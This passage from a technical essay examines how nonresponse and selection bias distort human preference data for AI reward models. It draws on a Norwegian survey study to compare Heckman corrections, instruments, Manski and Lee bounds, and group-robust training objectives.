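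According to the records, employment before the lockdown was 57%. The Heckman model estimated 83% using only the participants' data and the random incentives. Employment is a yes-or-no outcome, like a choice between two responses, and the researchers used the binary version of the model.

The error came from treating all nonrespondents alike. People who answered because of the incentive were more likely to have jobs than those who answered without an incentive. The model extended this trend, which implied that people who still did not answer were even more likely to have jobs. But many of them had probably never seen the invitation, and late reminders brought in people who were less likely to be employed. When Dutz and colleagues modeled refusing and not noticing separately, using both reminders and incentives, their estimates came closer to the truth.

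Annotators can also fail to answer for unrelated reasons. One may dislike both replies, and another may run out of time before reaching them. A bonus influences only the first person's decision. An annotation website can at least record whether a person opened the comparison, which Statistics Norway could not do with its emails.

Reweighting did not help either. In the group with the highest incentives, the survey overestimated the share of people who had lost their jobs by 2.1 percentage points. Weighting participants by age, gender, schooling and immigration status increased the error to 4.6 points.

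### Finding an instrument for preference data

An instrument must change which data enter the sample and have no other connection to the preference those data record. Randomization by the developer is the most reliable source of instruments, but not everything random meets both conditions.

One candidate correction is to assign prompts to people at random. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, explain why it matters who writes a prompt. If people judge answers to their own questions, medical experts will ask about specialized topics and also prefer technical answers. A reward model cannot then separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the experts' taste. Random assignment removes the link between topic and taste, although people's tastes still differ. It also ensures that both camps judge every kind of prompt. If only the gentle camp ever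 asked for feedback on poems, no correction could recover what the blunt camp wants there.

Allocating prompts at random does not make the prompt a valid instrument for skipping. The prompt meets the first condition, because people skip some prompts more than others, but it fails the second, because it also affects which reply a person prefers. Random allocation helps prevent a selection problem rather than correct one. The annotator's identity, which Howe suggests as a possible instrument, fails for a similar reason. It may work for measurements of an object, which should not depend on who takes them, but a preference depends on the annotator.

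A randomly chosen quality reviewer can meet both conditions. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, study settings such as bail, where courts learn whether defendants reoffend only if a judge releases them. If courts assign judges at random, a defendant whom a strict judge detained might have met a lenient one. Similarly, a developer could randomly assign each comparison to a strict or a lenient reviewer, who can delete it but not change it. With two reviewers, the method of Chen and colleagues estimates the rate of gentle choices as

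(gentle choices kept by the lenient reviewer − gentle choices kept by the strict one) / (all choices kept by the lenient reviewer − all choices kept by the strict one),

where each quantity is a share of the comparisons that the reviewer saw.

In the 90/10 example, 26% of all choices are gentle. Suppose the lenient reviewer keeps 95% of blunt choices and 75% of gentle ones, while the strict reviewer keeps 75% and 55%. Only 21% of the choices they keep are gentle. Measured as shares of all comparisons, the lenient reviewer keeps 19.5% as gentle choices and 89.8% in total, while the strict reviewer keeps 14.3% and 69.8%. The formula divides the difference in gentle choices by the difference in totals, giving 5.2/20 = 26%, the true rate.

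The formula works here because replacing the strict reviewer with the lenient one saves the same share, 20%, of blunt and gentle choices. If the strict reviewer kept 85% of blunt choices and 35% of gentle ones, the formula would give 58%. Chen and colleagues prove that it is right only if the difference between decision-makers is unrelated to the outcome in this way. They call this assumption overly strong and derive bounds for cases where it fails. The result is also only an average over both camps.

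Another option is to assign some data to sub-models at random, regardless of anyone's preference. Each sub-model would then receive a random sample of the whole population, 90% blunt and 10% gentle. The developer could learn only the average from that sample, and can already calculate it from the full data.

Random exploration becomes useful after release, when people see only replies from the sub-model assigned to them. If the developer wrongly sorts a user as preferring blunt replies, that user never gets a chance to approve of a gentle one. Suppose the system ignores the sorting for 10% of replies and picks one of two sub-models at random. Every user then sees the other sub-model's replies 5% of the time. Because the developer knows this probability exactly, importance weighting is enough, and each judgment of those replies counts 20 times. However, one reply in 20 then comes from the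 sub-model that seems to suit the user less, and the large weights make the estimates noisy.

Random invitations and incentives affect who answers, but often only slightly. In the Norwegian survey, the highest incentives changed participation by about 6 percentage points. The invitations and incentives also must not change the answers people give. Dutz and colleagues could check this against government records. They found that 98% of answers about applying for unemployment benefits matched the records, and accuracy barely varied with the incentive. No such record exists for preferences. A bonus could lead annotators to click anything just to get paid, so the developer should check whether people who receive it repeat their choices less consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers must establish whether responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them, which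 is especially important for answers people give only for a bonus.

Even a weak incentive can reveal, without any selection model, that the people who answer are unrepresentative. In the Norwegian survey, 7.5% of participants offered no incentive had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% of those offered the highest incentives. Random assignment makes the invited groups alike, so a difference between their participants implies that willingness to answer is related to what is being measured. A developer could likewise compare the share of gentle choices at different bonuses.

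### Bounds when no correction is credible

Without a good instrument, the developer can report the range of answers that the data allow. Manski (1989) pointed out that this requires almost no assumptions. If a share r of people answer and a share p of them choose B, then the share of everyone who would choose B lies between

rp and rp + (1 − r).

The lower bound is the share of people who would choose B if everyone who didn't answer chose A, and the upper bound is the share if they all chose B. If 90% of people answer and 26% of those choose B, the range is 23% to 33%. Its width equals the share who didn't answer, however many people the developer recruits.

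In the Norwegian survey, where more than half of those invited did not answer, this method put the employment rate between 30% and 83%. Requiring the range to hold at every incentive level narrowed it only to 34–83%. Both ranges contain the true rate of 57%. Dutz and colleagues then assumed that people who did not answer differed from participants in the same direction as those whom the incentives had persuaded. The resulting ranges were much narrower but missed the true value for all six outcomes in the records.

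The bounds can be completely uninformative for a minority. If 10% of annotators never answered, the entire gentle camp could be among them, and the data would then place no limits on what that camp prefers.

Lee (2009) developed bounds for a related problem, in which a treatment changes who answers. A developer can use them to check whether a bonus for answering alters people's choices, assuming that the bonus never makes anyone less likely to answer. Suppose the bonus raises the response rate from 70% to 80%. Then one in eight people who answered with the bonus would not have answered without it, but the developer doesn't know which ones. If 24% of the people who answered with the bonus chose B, removing an eighth of them gives 13% if everyone removed chose B, and 27% if everyone removed chose A. If 20% of the people who answered without the bonus chose B, the effect of the bonus on people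 who would answer either way is between −7 and +7 points. Dutz and colleagues used Lee's approach and found that their incentives had little or no effect on answers.

Bounds also help when the developer is unsure how many people are in the wrong cluster. In the earlier table, if the minority makes up between 50% and 80% of its cluster, its rate of choosing B is between 68% and 98%. The developer can then conclude that this group prefers the gentle reply, but can't tell how strongly.

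### Changing how the sub-models train

Soft assignment is the simplest change. It removes the distortion without making predictions worse for the majority when the conditions described earlier hold, including several comparisons per person. Its main drawback is the extra computation, because every comparison trains every sub-model.

A minimum group share can keep a small cluster from disappearing. Consider a 1% minority whose members each make five comparisons, and suppose the developer knows both camps' preferences. With the true share in the assignment rule, only people who choose B all five times enter the minority's cluster. If the rule never lets a group's share fall below 5%, four B-choices are enough:

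| Share used in the rule | Minority members found | Share of the cluster from the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (true) | 33% | 9% |
| 5% (minimum) | 74% | 47% |

The minimum more than doubles the number of minority members in the cluster, but nearly half of the cluster now comes from the majority. Only about 7 in every 1,000 majority members move to the wrong cluster, so the majority loses little. The minority loses more, because its sub-model learns a diluted preference unless the developer also corrects for the sorting errors. Giving everybody a minimum training weight, as in Kim and colleagues' leaky update, dilutes small groups in a similar way.

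Group-robust objectives train one model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. On a prompt that divides the camps in the 90/10 example, the average log-losses would be as follows:

| Model | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit to everyone (chooses A 74% of the time) | 0.51 | 1.14 | 0.57 |
| Best fit to the worse-off camp (chooses A 50% of the time) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
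| Separate, correct sub-models | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The robust model helps the minority considerably by rating the options equally, but this raises the majority's loss by 0.18 and the average by 0.12. The objective adds no loss where the groups agree, so the total increase depends on how often they conflict. In Chakraborty and colleagues' tests with simulated users, the second group did better and the first did not do measurably worse.

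A small cluster of careless annotators can determine the result of such an objective. Suppose everyone chooses A 80% of the time except for one cluster that answers at random. That cluster's loss is lowest when the model chooses A 50% of the time, so the objective makes the model do this for everyone, and the majority's loss rises from 0.50 to 0.69. Under Chidambaram and colleagues' regret-based objective, with regret measured in log-loss, the model would choose A 66% of the time, and the majority's loss would rise only to 0.55.

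Neither objective protects a group that the loop failed to identify. In the example with randomly scattered starting values, the loop stopped with one blunt sub-model and one nearly indifferent one. Minimizing the larger of these two groups' regrets gives a model that chooses A 68% of the time. This reduces the real minority's loss only from 1.14 to 1.00, whereas using the correct groups would have reduced it to 0.69.
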